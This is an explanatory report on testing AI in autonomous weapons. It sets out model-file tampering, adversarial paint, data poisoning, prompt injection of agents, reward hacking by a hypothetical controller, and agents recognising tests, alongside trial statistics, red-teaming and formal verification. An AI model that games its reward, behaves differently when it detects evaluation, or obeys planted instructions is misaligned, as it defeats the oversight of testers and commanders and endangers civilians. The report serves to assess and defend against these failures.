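# Security testing and behaviour testing of AI in autonomous weapons

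## Attacks on a weapon's AI and errors the AI makes unprovoked

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon, under the same directive, engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Israeli Harpy, which has been able to detect and destroy radar emitters since the early 1990s, as arguably autonomous. A more recent example is the V2U, a munition that Russia deployed in February 2025 and that reportedly uses AI to choose and attack targets with no operator in control.

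The AI component of such a weapon is a learned model, with the data, software and hardware it needs to run. "Learned" means that a training procedure, rather than an engineer, produced the rule for telling a missile launcher from a lorry. The procedure derived the rule from examples and stored it as a large set of numbers. An unauthorised party causes a security failure by deliberately acting on the system, its data, its model or its inputs. A behavioural failure comes from the AI's own learned behaviour, with no attacker involved. Either may end in an unintended engagement, which is a use of force that the commander or operator did not intend.

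A weapon can pass security testing and fail behaviour testing, or the reverse. Security testers look for ways to reach the weapon's AI and make it fail, while behaviour testers run the AI under the conditions it will meet and record what it gets wrong.

### One munition, four failures

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area, finds a target and dives on it. In a hypothetical example, the munition carries a camera, and a learned target recogniser gives every vehicle in each frame a label, such as "launcher", "tractor" or "bus", with a confidence score. When the score for "launcher" passes a set threshold, the munition attacks without anyone confirming the target.

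*An intruder alters the model file.* Technicians copy the file containing the recogniser's numbers from a maintenance laptop to each munition. The intruder breaks into the laptop and replaces the file with one that makes the recogniser label buses as launchers. The camera works, the weather is clear, and the munition runs the new file correctly. *AI and International Security*, written by Puscas in 2023 for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes a similar case. A third party gains access to an armed drone's classification model and alters the categories "enemy" and "non-enemy" in its data. The drone reports civilian buses as military vehicles with high confidence, and its operators, short of time, approve the strike.

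*The enemy paints its launchers.* Enemy soldiers paint a pattern on their launchers that makes the recogniser label the launchers as tractors. They need no access to the munition, the laptop or the file. The pattern is an adversarial input, which is an object, pattern, signal or text that someone has made to cause a model to err. Puscas also describes this kind of attack. In her example, an actor who cannot break into a drone's software paints military insignia on civilian buses and other markings on the real targets, so that the drone picks out the buses and misses the targets. Her operators notice, hold their fire and switch the recognition software off, but the hypothetical munition has no operator at that point who could notice the error.

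A munition whose AI was trained on pictures of tractors and launchers in summer fields may attack a tractor in snow. Under snow, a tractor with a raised loader has an outline close to that of a launcher. The cause of the error is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Air Force, gives nearly the same example: a model with no training data from below-freezing weather will not be accurate in it. Less obvious changes, such as dirt on a sensor, a slowly changing landscape or an update to the sensor's software, can also cause distribution shift. The operator cannot count on a warning because, according to the chapter, models cannot reliably detect that an input lies outside their training data.

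*A controller earns points without searching the whole area.* Suppose a second learned component steers the munition while it searches. Its developers trained it in simulation, rewarding it with one point for each launcher detected, and expected it to sweep the whole area. The trained controller instead circles a single launcher and detects it repeatedly, because this earns the same points with less flying. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure in a way its designers did not intend. The example adapts Puscas's hypothetical example about military trucks, which borrows from a well-known story about a cleaning robot. The robot was rewarded for the dust it collected, so it threw dust into a corner and collected it again.

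Four questions sort the cases: whether there is an attacker, what changed, which property the system lost, and what would repair it.

| Case | Attacker | What changed | Property lost | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered model file | Yes, with access to the laptop | The model | Integrity of the model | Restore a clean file, close the way in, check every file before loading |
| Painted launchers | Yes, with no access to the weapon | The scene in front of the camera | Robustness of recognition | Retrain on such patterns, add a different kind of sensor, monitor the outputs |
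| Tractors in snow | No | The weather | Robustness of recognition | Collect snow data and retrain, or forbid use in snow |
| Circling controller | No | Nothing | Match between the reward and the purpose | Rewrite the reward and retrain |

In computer security, a file has integrity when nobody has altered it without authority. The other two standard security properties are confidentiality, which an enemy breaks by extracting the model or its training data, and availability, which an enemy breaks by slowing or stopping the system. The National Academies define robustness as the ability of a component to meet mission requirements when the operating environment varies.

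A wrong diagnosis matters mainly because it leads to the wrong repair. Restoring a clean model file undoes an intruder's changes, but the model will still fail on paint and snow. Training on ten thousand pictures of snow won't fix the controller, which may circle even when it recognises every launcher correctly.

Restoring the clean file also does not help if the intruder tampered with the training data. This is called data poisoning, and its aim is to make the trained model err, either generally or on a chosen trigger. The model is then already faulty when it leaves the factory, so a check that the file on the munition matches the file from the factory will pass.

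### The painted pattern belongs to both classes

The paint is a security failure by cause, because an unauthorised party deliberately alters the munition's inputs. But it exploits a behavioural weakness that existed before the attack. The recogniser learned to rely on image features that do not reliably distinguish launchers from tractors. Either snow or a deliberately painted pattern can disturb those features. Puscas's list of unintended failures includes "natural adversarial examples", which are inputs that defeat a model even though no attacker has altered them.

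Either kind of assessment can therefore miss this attack if the testers don't show the munition a launcher painted to fool its recogniser. A penetration test, which is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses, may correctly show that nobody can reach the laptop or the file. A behaviour test may correctly show a low error rate on thousands of ordinary vehicles, in sun and in snow.

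An enemy needs some knowledge of the recogniser to design a good pattern. Makers of adversarial inputs normally want full access to the target model, including its parameters and training data, though Puscas cites attacks that worked with little or no access. An enemy might break in, steal the model file and use it to design the pattern. It might instead design the pattern against a more accessible model and hope that it also works on the target, a possibility that the National Academies call transferability. Unlike the theft, this would leave no traces for a security team to find.

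Paint can even affect a munition's AI before the munition exists. If a military collects its training pictures by watching enemy vehicles, the enemy can choose what those pictures show and so poison the model without breaking into a computer. The National Academies name camouflage, concealment and deception as possible ways to poison training data and labels, as well as to mislead a finished model.

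An enemy who paints a pattern to fool a model can change it after the model is retrained, whereas snow does not adapt. A model retrained on one pattern may therefore fail on the next. The National Academies found that defences built against known attacks are not effective against novel ones, while gains in robustness often reduce ordinary performance. Researchers have tested such patterns on aerial images, and the results help show how practical the threat is, but the weakness does not depend on any one experiment.

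### Terms for checking and testing

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that it serves its purpose in its intended setting. Suppose the munition's specification calls for a certain hit rate on launchers in clear daylight, but commanders plan to use it over snow. The recogniser can meet that rate and pass verification, but it would fail validation over snow. The gap is wider for the circling controller, which easily meets its written specification if that specification is "maximise detections". Puscas describes this as a mismatch between the design specification, which developers build into a system, and the revealed specification, which is what the system does once deployed.

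Test and evaluation is the wider activity of running trials and judging the results to inform a decision, such as whether to buy or field the weapon. American practice divides the trials into developmental tests, which engineers run while the design can still change, and operational tests, in which typical users try the system under realistic conditions. Directive 3000.09 requires both kinds of test, as well as verification and validation. Its glossary spells out the abbreviations for "verification and validation" and "test and evaluation" but doesn't define either term.

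Any test against an attacker also needs a threat model, a statement of who may attack, what they know, what they can reach and what they want. Without one, the claim that a munition resists attack means little, because the attacker could be a stranger with a laptop or an enemy service that has recovered an unexploded munition. A red team plays the adversary against a system under agreed rules, and the threat model sets what the team may use. An assurance case then records the claims about the system, the evidence for each claim, and the argument that connects them.

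### Recognisers, controllers and agents

"The AI" in a weapon may mean quite different things, and they do not fail alike.

A fixed recogniser turns an image into a label and a score, and its parameters do not change in flight. It fails by mislabelling images. The cause may be distribution shift, an adversarial input, poisoned training data or a spurious correlation, which is a learned link between two things that merely appeared together. In an example from Puscas, the navigation system of an uncrewed ground vehicle repeatedly detects trees beside warehouses and learns to treat one as a sign of the other. Testers can show a recogniser a large set of labelled images and count its mistakes. They may choose the wrong images, but it is usually clear what counts as a mistake.

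A reward-trained controller chooses a series of actions, each of which changes the situation it faces next. Its developers assign numbers to outcomes, perhaps plus one for a detection and minus one for a near collision, rather than label the right action for every situation. Training then pushes the controller towards the highest total. As a result, it can fail even if it identifies every object correctly. Apart from reward hacking, it may reach its goal but cause harmful side effects that the reward left out. Counting mislabelled images will not expose either fault. Testers have to watch whole missions and compare them with what the designers wanted, which the designers may never have written down in full.

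A language-model agent is built on a large language model, a system trained on text that can follow instructions. The agent reads messages and reports, plans steps, and operates other software to carry them out. Such agents are characteristically vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in the material that the model reads. In the indirect form, a third party plants the instruction in material such as an image or an audio clip, and the victim is the user who unknowingly asks the model about it. As with the painted launcher, the attacker does not break into any system. The examples in Puscas date from 2023 and concern chatbots, where the harm might be a link to a malicious website. An agent with authority to task a drone could carry out the planted instruction itself.

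Even without an attacker, an agent may misread an order or pursue it by steps the commander never authorised. It may also be able to tell that it is being evaluated, which the research literature calls evaluation awareness and this report calls test recognition. If the agent can tell a test from real use, its good conduct in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in the field. The munition's recogniser does not have this problem, because it processes a picture of a launcher in the same way on a range and in a war.

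AI agents are currently closer to target selection than to the warhead. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report of June 2026, quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer on a network of AI agents that would give commanders faster access to information while "keeping human judgment at the center" of targeting decisions. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, and Just Security finds it unclear where such agents would fall under its definitions. An agent at a headquarters could pass a wrong target to a munition that works correctly, and testing the munition alone would not reveal the agent's error.

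### The paired standard in US policy

Directive 3000.09 puts the two concerns into one sentence. The part of the military that owns a weapon must provide for monitoring, so as to learn when a change in the design or the operating environment calls for further testing. The aim is "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will "continue to avoid unintended engagements and resist interference by unauthorized parties". The same pair of requirements appears four times in the text, among the duties of the research and engineering chief, the director of operational testing and the military services, and again in the section on testing. (The directive also sets up a procedure for senior approval, and Senator Gallego (2026) has objected to the risks of a rapid rewrite, which a presidential memorandum ordered on 5 June 2026.)

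A munition must meet both requirements. It fails the standard if it attacks tractors in snow or if an intruder can swap its model file, however well it meets the other requirement. It must also *continue* to meet both, so passing before fielding is not enough, because the operating environment changes, for example with the first winter or a new paint scheme.

Two of the four cases are harder to place within the pair. Paint that makes a bus resemble a launcher leads to an unintended engagement, but paint that hides a launcher leads to no engagement, and whether it counts as "interference" is debatable because the directive doesn't define the word. Other passages do cover it: the military services must design AI-equipped weapons to be resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing", and the glossary lists decoys among the causes of failure. The circling controller falls outside both halves,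 because it attacks nobody and nobody has interfered with it. It is covered instead by the broader requirement that weapons function as anticipated, and by a requirement to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior" during testing.

The glossary's definition of "failure" lists attacks and errors together: human error, coding errors, cyber-attacks, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations. The 2012 version already grouped coding errors with enemy cyber-attacks, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. This is sensible for a commander, because hitting the wrong vehicle does the same damage whatever the cause, but it gives a tester little help in deciding whom to send.

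The directive also does not put a number on "sufficient". It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, not as reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. It leaves the research and engineering chief to set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

### Two published classifications

Puscas divides the risks of AI into three groups. Safety risks are inherent in how developers build AI systems and how those systems work, and the resulting failures are unintended. Cybersecurity risks are deliberate attacks on what a system learns or does. Human–machine interaction risks come from users, who may trust the system too much or too little, which can cause accidents even when the technology works as intended. The snow and the circling controller belong under safety, and the altered file and the paint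 under cybersecurity.

This scheme covers all four cases and gives the operator a separate heading. In the story of the altered labels, the intruder corrupted the drone, but the buses burned because people under time pressure accepted a high confidence score. A classification limited to attackers and algorithms would omit the operators' decision and how it could be improved through better training, a clearer display or more time to decide.

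Puscas's scheme sorts failures by intent, which is a weakness because intent is often invisible when the failure happens. A crew that sees a bus labelled "launcher" cannot tell from the screen whether the cause is an intruder in the system, someone who painted the bus to fool the AI, or the weather. Classifying the paint as a cybersecurity problem also suggests assigning it to network defenders, who cannot retrain a recogniser. Puscas acknowledges that robustness and cybersecurity problems often overlap. The overlap does little harm for her purpose, which was to support confidence-building measures between states, but someone dividing work between test teams has to decide which team handles the problems that fit both categories.

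The National Academies write that the "most likely risks" come through cyber access to the AI components, meaning the data, the model, the software or the output, so strong cyber defence is the first line of protection. Their committee found that existing research on attacks assumes unimpeded access to the model, and judged such attacks unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems with their usual protections.

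This shows a test team with limited money where to begin, so it doesn't have to pursue every attack in the academic literature. The chapter also groups attacks and accidents under one term, "AI corruption", which covers "deliberate or unintentional manipulation" of data, hardware or software. Heavy rain and fog count as possible sources. Corruption lowers the quality of the AI's output, which testers can measure, for instance by precision (the share of reported launchers that really are launchers) or recall (the share of real launchers that the munition reports). Testers can use the same measurements whether the cause is paint or snow, without first establishing intent.

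The losses are considerable, though. The definition excludes the circling controller, which does what its training rewarded without any manipulation of its data, hardware or software. The ranking is also a committee's judgement, and the chapter gives no count of incidents to support it. It is most convincing for systems that stay behind military networks. A loitering munition may come down intact in enemy territory, which makes "unimpeded access" to its model more plausible.

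The chapter qualifies its opening ranking by warning that an adversary can also attack a system by altering the environment, without passing through the traditional attack surface (the set of points where an attacker can try to enter a system, affect it or extract data from it). It recommends research on red-teaming for two separate scenarios, one in which the adversary compromises cybersecurity and then attacks the AI, and one in which it uses camouflage, concealment and denial without compromising cybersecurity. A test programme based only on the opening ranking would prepare for altered files but omit physical changes such as paint.

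## What tests can prove about random failures and about attacks

Suppose a military will accept the munition only if it strikes the wrong vehicle in fewer than one encounter in a thousand. Testers need such a limit to decide how many trials to run. For random failures, a short calculation gives the number of trials. No similar calculation exists for attacks by an adversary, and running more trials of the same kind does not help.

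### The limit from a run of clean trials

Let p be the chance that the munition attacks the wrong vehicle in one encounter. If the encounters are independent, the chance of n encounters without an error is (1 − p)^n. Testers who have seen no errors want to know how large p could still plausibly be. By convention they take the value at which so clean a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

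This value is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is roughly 3/n. It takes 299 trials without a failure to bring the limit below 1%, 2,995 to bring it below 0.1%, and almost 30,000 to bring it below 0.01%. If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and testers need about 4,700 trials to reach 0.1%.

After 299 clean trials, the munition may be flawless or may err in nearly 1% of encounters, so the 1% limit is not an estimate of its error rate. A munition that errs in exactly 1% of encounters has a 5% chance of passing all 299 trials. If a developer retrains the model twenty times and every version has that error rate, one version will pass on average. Anyone interpreting the result therefore needs to know how many earlier versions failed.

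The limit also applies only to the unit the testers counted. If the munition passes 50 vehicles on each flight, a rate of 0.1% per vehicle comes to about 5% per flight.

### What the calculation assumes

The trials must be independent. Suppose the testers film 30 tractors and cut each film into 100 pictures, which gives them 3,000 pictures. If the recogniser gets either all the pictures of a tractor right or all of them wrong, the testers have only 30 independent trials, and the limit is 9.5% instead of 0.1%.

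The trials must also be representative, meaning they include the conditions of use in the right proportions. Suppose the recogniser errs on 5% of tractors in snow and on none elsewhere. If only three of 300 trials take place in snow, the testers have an 86% chance of seeing no error, and they will then report an error rate of at most 1%. In a winter campaign the munition will err at five times that rate. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), by staff of the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, warns that testers may need more data than they can feasibly collect. Uncommon scenarios are then likely to be missing.

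Test results also assume that the weapon in use is the same as the one tested, and a software update breaks that assumption. If the update retrains the model, the count of trials starts again at zero. If it changes only the radio, the old trials may still apply, but the testers have to argue why. Hardware can change without any update, and Kapusta and colleagues list ageing sensors, failing actuators and material fatigue among the causes.

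Finally, the testers must notice a failure when it happens. A mislabelled tractor is easy to notice, but the controller that circles one launcher is harder to catch because a flight with forty detections may look like a success. Failures are also harder to find if an agent can recognise a test, because it may behave differently in trials and in use.

### The cost of proving that failures are rare

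*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same formula to self-driving cars. Traffic in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

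This case requires the fewest miles, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years and involve 96 deaths. To show that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, it would have to drive 11 billion miles over about 500 years. If the cars were only 5% safer, it would need 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock call even these results optimistic, because the calculations treat the human death rate as known and fixed, although it had been falling for decades.

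More frequent failures take fewer trials to measure. Two months of driving would be enough to show that the fleet's rate of reported injuries is no higher than 77 per 100 million miles. Testing the munition against its target of one wrong attack in 1,000 encounters is also practical, particularly if the testers fly it without a warhead and record what it would have attacked. But if a military expects its munitions to pass 100,000 civilian vehicles in a campaign and wants the expected number of wrong attacks to be below one, it needs about 300,000 trials without a wrong attack. Those trials would have to cover the seasons and regions of the campaign.

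The number of trials needed also depends on the confidence level. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components. At that level, about 700 trials without a failure would support the claim of a 0.1% failure rate, instead of 3,000. To quantify the directive's "sufficient confidence", a military therefore has to choose both a failure rate and a confidence level.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot demonstrate safety, and they recommend supplementing it with simulation, accelerated testing, mathematical modelling and pilot studies. A simulator could produce 300,000 encounters quickly, but the limit would apply only to simulated encounters. The developer would still have to show that simulated snow causes errors as often as real snow does.

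### Why the limit does not cover an attacker

Let a be the share of encounters in which the munition meets an attack. Let p0 be its failure rate in ordinary encounters and p1 its failure rate under attack. Then:

Total failure rate = (1 − a)·p0 + a·p1

Suppose the enemy has painted one vehicle in five, so that a = 0.2. The munition fails in 0.1% of ordinary encounters and in 60% of encounters with painted vehicles. Its overall failure rate is 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.6, or about 12%. Cutting the failure rate in ordinary encounters by a factor of ten would still leave the overall rate at about 12%. The testers' 3,000 failure-free trials included no painted vehicles, so they put an upper bound only on p0, the failure rate in ordinary encounters.

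The formula works for one kind of failure at a time, so testers need separate totals for wrong attacks and for missed targets.

Records of past use do not give a and p1, because the enemy chooses both after studying the weapon. A munition may meet no painted vehicles in its first month of use and many in its second, once the enemy has recovered an unexploded munition and designed a paint pattern to defeat it. The two numbers are also linked, because an enemy has more reason to paint vehicles if the paint works.

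Random sampling also measures how common failures are, which is the wrong quantity when an enemy is looking for them. Suppose one paint pattern in a million makes the recogniser fail. Testers who try 3,000 patterns at random have a 99.7% chance of seeing no failure, and they can correctly report that fewer than 0.1% of patterns defeat the recogniser. But an enemy does not choose patterns at random, and if it finds the bad one once, it can paint it on every launcher.

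Testers can run trials with vehicles painted in a particular pattern. If the munition passes 300 such trials, the usual calculation puts p1 at or below 1% for that pattern, at the distances and in the light the testers used. But a commander needs to know p1 for the best pattern the enemy can find and apply, and trials with the testers' own patterns set no upper limit on that.

A cautious planner could assume the worst and set p1 to 1. The total failure rate is then at most p0 + a, so the planner can limit it by limiting a. For instance, the military might use the munition only briefly, before an enemy has time to study it. This is a reasonable way to reduce the risk, but it depends on a judgement about the enemy that no number of clean trials can replace.

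### When a red team finds nothing

Suppose a red team makes 300 attempts to defeat the munition and every one fails. The rule of 3/n does not show that at most 1% of enemy attacks would succeed, because many of the attempts will be variations on a few ideas, so they are not independent, and the team did not draw them at random from the attacks an enemy might try. The result covers only the methods the team thought of, with the access and time it had, and puts no limit on how often other methods would succeed.

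Security testing also doesn't establish an upper limit on the rate of random failures. A team that spends three weeks trying to replace the model file may never test the recogniser on a tractor in snow.

A successful attack is much stronger evidence than an unsuccessful search, because it proves that a weakness exists and that people with a given level of access can use it. The sponsor of a red team can make an unsuccessful search more informative by planting known weaknesses beforehand. If the team finds only two out of ten, its failure to find others is weak evidence that there are none. If it finds all ten, it is evidently good at finding weaknesses of that kind, though the enemy may look for another kind.

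Kapusta and colleagues give an example much like the painted launcher. A penetration testing team and a safety board both accept a system because neither tests it with adversarial inputs. Even combined, their results don't show how the system responds to such inputs.

### What formal verification can add

A sample of test inputs omits nearly all the inputs an enemy could choose. Formal verification of a neural network instead uses a mathematical proof to cover a whole set of inputs at once.

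The verifier is a program that receives a network, a property and a time limit. A typical property takes one picture of a launcher that the recogniser labels correctly, and requires the label to stay the same if every pixel can vary by up to a small amount. Many verifiers calculate lower and upper bounds on the values each layer of the network could produce, working forward to the output. If the lower bound on the score for "launcher" is higher than the upper bound for every other label, the property holds. If the bounds are too loose to decide, the program divides the problem into smaller parts and tries again. It ends with a proof, a counterexample or no answer in the time allowed.

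Within the stated range, a proof is stronger than any number of trials. It holds even against an enemy with a complete copy of the model, so p1 is zero for that picture and that range. A different picture of the same launcher needs a new proof.

Verifiers can still handle only small networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest between thirteen tools and describes verification as an open problem "despite significant efforts over the last years". One of its image benchmarks uses 64 by 64 pixel pictures. A munition has to locate vehicles in its camera images as well as label them, which is harder to verify. For this task, the previous year's competition used a much reduced version of a standard object detector on 52 by 52 pixel pictures (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International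 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A high-definition video frame has about 770 times as many pixels.

*LipSSD* (2026), a paper on making object detectors more robust, concludes that formal verification does not yet apply to large detection models. It also discusses randomised smoothing, in which the detector processes many copies of a picture with random noise added and combines the results. One version gives guarantees for an object's position and label if the total change to the picture stays within a set limit. The method is hard to use where detection has to be fast, as in a munition about to dive.

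Some limits would remain even if verifiers were faster. A developer has to describe the set of inputs in pixels, and nobody can do that for every way a launcher might look under snow or paint. Verifiers also usually check only that the label stays the same, so if the recogniser already labels a tractor as a launcher, a verifier may prove that it does so consistently.

Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds its results, so a picture close to the boundary between two labels may get one label in the proof and another on the munition's chip. Ladner and colleagues fixed the software versions and processor on which they checked counterexamples, and acknowledge that borderline results still depend on such details. Verifiers can also contain mistakes. The competition awarded 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one.

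Proofs are more useful when a network has few inputs and each has a physical meaning. The competition's benchmarks include small aircraft collision-avoidance networks that take five numbers describing distances, angles and speeds. A developer might prove that a small flight controller never commands a dive outside an assigned area if the position reading is correct. Such a controller would prevent some unintended engagements even if the recogniser were wrong, but it would not help if the enemy falsified the position.

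### The structure of an assurance case

Clean trials, red-team reports and proofs answer different questions, and the person who decides whether to field the munition has to combine them. An assurance case does this through claims, evidence and argument. Kapusta and colleagues begin with a general claim that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. The developer then has to support that claim with evidence, and one part of the case for the munition might read:

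- Claim: in daylight, without snow and without an attack, the munition attacks the wrong vehicle in fewer than one encounter in 1,000.
- Evidence: the testers ran 3,000 trials and saw no wrong attack.
- Argument: the testers chose separate sites in the proportions that commanders expect, used the model and sensor that the military will field, and checked every vehicle on the ground.

The argument contains the assumptions behind the 3/n rule. A critic can accept that the 3,000 trials took place and still reject the conclusion, for example because all the sites were in one valley. The munition would need separate claims for snow, paint and altered files, each with its own evidence.

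*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) concludes that when the system is an AI agent, the weak part of the case is the argument connecting the data to the claims. Testers may have clear claims and plenty of data, but no good reason to think the fielded agent will behave like the one they tested.

### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

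The paper is about agents that help commanders plan and direct forces, such as the network of agents that the Pentagon announced in June 2026 with a promise of "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, mainly from the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO. They extracted 240 practices, each a distinct test or evaluation activity, and asked what each one assumes about the system under test. They kept an assumption only if a method's description states or directly implies it. They also conducted a dozen interviews, mostly with people they knew.

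They then compared the assumptions with seven properties of agents: lasting memory, changeable objectives, a growing set of tools, open-ended actions, a free choice of information sources, variation that builds up from step to step, and delegation to other agents. They concluded that these properties weaken all eight assumptions. Their study does not cover classical machine learning, so the assessment of the munition's fixed recogniser in the last column below is not theirs.

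| Assumption | What testers take for granted | How an agent weakens it | Does it hold for a fixed recogniser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | They can sort behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | It combines tools into new sequences of actions | Partly: the list of labels is fixed, but similar pictures may get different labels |
| Known inputs | They can specify the inputs when they design the test | It chooses its own sources, which may contain planted instructions | Partly: the input is always a camera picture, but weather and paint change the scene |
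| Fixed connections | The connected tools and platforms stay as tested | It may gain tools and subagents after certification | Yes, until someone refits the munition |
| Repeatability | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory may carry over | Yes, if the trials use separate scenes |
| Current evidence | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes while its version number stays the same | Only for the model: seasons, sensors and enemy vehicles still change |
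| Stable objective | The goal stays fixed from test design to use | It may reorder its priorities | Yes: it has no goal to revise |
| Composability | Parts behave in the whole system as they did alone | Agents act on one another's free-text messages | Partly: the controller decides which views the recogniser receives |
| Supervision | An operator understands the system and has time to intervene | It acts quickly and delegates work that the operator cannot follow | No: nobody confirms the munition's targets |

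The paper illustrates the assumptions with hypothetical examples. In one, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another, and moving the unit that protects the main force an hour before the main force commits itself. A tester who sorts outputs by type would class both moves as "unit reassignment" and might test only the harmless one.

In another example, an agent keeps a record of ships at sea and passes it from one watch officer to the next. The record mixes the agent's own inferences with real observations, without marking which is which. The agent's behaviour now depends on memories that did not exist during the original test, but no rule requires a new test because nobody has changed the software.

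In one planning example, composability fails because three subagents produce supply, strike and intelligence plans that are each valid alone but assume different positions and timetables. The fault appears only when another agent combines the plans. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which two models each complied with less than 3% of malicious requests, but an attacker who combined the models obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time. The experiment did not involve a command system, but it shows that test results for two separate models may not apply to the pair.

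### The narrower claims that remain

Richard and colleagues find no support for broad claims about how a whole agent system will behave. They derive ten narrower claims and conclude that testers could support some of them if the methods mature.

Three claims concern what testers can specify in advance. The first is that the military can declare a bounded role and setting for the agent and test samples of its behaviour within them, as developers of automated cars do with road types, weather and speeds. A battlefield is harder to describe than a road network, because an opponent is trying to change it. The second is that testers can judge the agent's whole sequence of steps instead of its final answer. Language models can help grade these sequences, but the paper cites work in which altering an agent's written reasoning, without changing its actions, raised the graders' false-positive rate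 by up to 90%. The third is that a separate program can check consequential actions against written rules and block any that break them. Such a program can enforce "no strike request without approval" more easily than "follow the commander's intent".

Three more claims concern stability. Testers would have to distinguish a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation, trace it to a cause, and make sure a correction reaches every copy of the faulty information in time. The paper gives the most practical detail on measuring variation. Testers run the same task many times with the same model, tools and starting memory, and record how much the results vary. Correction is harder because an agent may already have passed the faulty information to others and acted on it.

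The last four claims apply to groups of agents. Testers would have to show that results for single agents hold for the group, and that they can observe the messages between agents, trace failures to their origin, and detect behaviour that arises only in the group. The obstacle here may simply be statistical, since the paper cites a finding that seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than the variation between runs.

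Some of this evidence can come only from use. Richard and colleagues therefore treat fielding as a decision that the military keeps reviewing. Test results would have an expiry condition, and a named party would be responsible for any remaining uncertainty.

### How far the argument holds

The paper acknowledges its main limits. It uses public documents, so classified programmes may already have filled some of the gaps. It infers the strain on each assumption from descriptions of agents and test methods, without testing any agents. It does not assess whether supervision can work, and many of the methods it recommends come from preprints that nobody has validated in military command. The main text also doesn't give the number of the 240 practices that depend on each assumption, so readers cannot tell which failure would do the most damage.

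The claim that agents weaken repeatability needs qualifying, because the 3/n rule already allows for random variation. Testers can still put an upper limit on an agent's failure rate for a mission if they reset it to the same state before each run and count the whole mission as one trial. The rule does not hold if they count the steps within a mission as separate trials, or let the agent carry memories from one mission into the next. The paper's proposal for measuring variation relies on the same kind of reset.

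A military can restore other assumptions by clearing the agent's memory between missions, fixing its list of tools and forbidding new subagents. According to the paper, freezing the memory of the agent that tracks ships would remove the capability that the navy wanted. For tasks close to the use of force, a buyer may still accept that loss to get an agent that testers can assess. The paper's argument is therefore strongest against agents with lasting memory and open access to tools.

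The clean-trial limit is useful for the fixed recogniser if the testers sample the right scenes, because repeatability, fixed connections and a stable objective hold well enough. Composability needs more care. If the recogniser mislabels 0.1% of frames and the munition attacks after a single wrong frame, a tractor that stays in view for 500 frames could face a risk of being attacked of up to 39%, assuming the errors are independent. Errors usually aren't independent, so the testers have to measure whole encounters.

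None of the eight assumptions covers an opponent who deliberately chooses inputs that the system handles badly. Richard and colleagues discuss planted instructions and recommend red-teaming groups of agents as a whole, but an agent or a recogniser could satisfy all eight assumptions in testing and still fail when an enemy searches for its weak points. For an agent that reads intelligence reports, repeated runs on genuine reports measure p0, but not what happens when the enemy writes one of the reports.

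## Penetration tests of weapon software, networks and model files

However many trials a munition passes, an enemy may still find a way to attack it, so militaries also have people attack their own weapons. A conventional security assessment starts with an agreed plan, followed by two kinds of test, a report, repairs and a retest.

### From the test plan to the retest

The sponsor first decides what the testers may attack. For the munition, the scope might include the maintenance laptop, the radio link, the mission-planning computer and the munition itself. The threat model then sets the enemy's assumed skill. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the Pentagon's four tiers of attacker. "Nascent" attackers have little organised capability and only public information. "Limited" attackers use publicly available tools against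 easily reached networks, while "moderate" attackers can customise malicious software and get into more isolated networks. "Advanced" attackers combine several intelligence sources in long operations and may know the target system in detail.

The plan also specifies what access the attacker starts with. An insider has an account and physical access. A near-sider, such as a visitor touring a ship, has physical access but no account, and a remote user has neither.

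In a cooperative vulnerability assessment, the testers work openly with the people who built and operate the weapon, because the aim is to list as many weaknesses as possible. The testers may receive design documents, accounts and a list of software versions. They scan for known flaws, try passwords and check whether the documented protections are switched on.

In an adversarial assessment, a red team attacks the weapon while its usual crew and network defenders do their jobs. The team pursues a military goal, such as replacing a munition's model file without the crew noticing. Testers judge whether the system kept the team out, whether anyone detected the attack, and whether the crew responded and recovered. A weapon can therefore do well even if the red team gets in, provided the crew notices the altered file and restores a clean one in time for the mission. The Pentagon calls a system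 survivable if it keeps its critical capabilities under expected threats.

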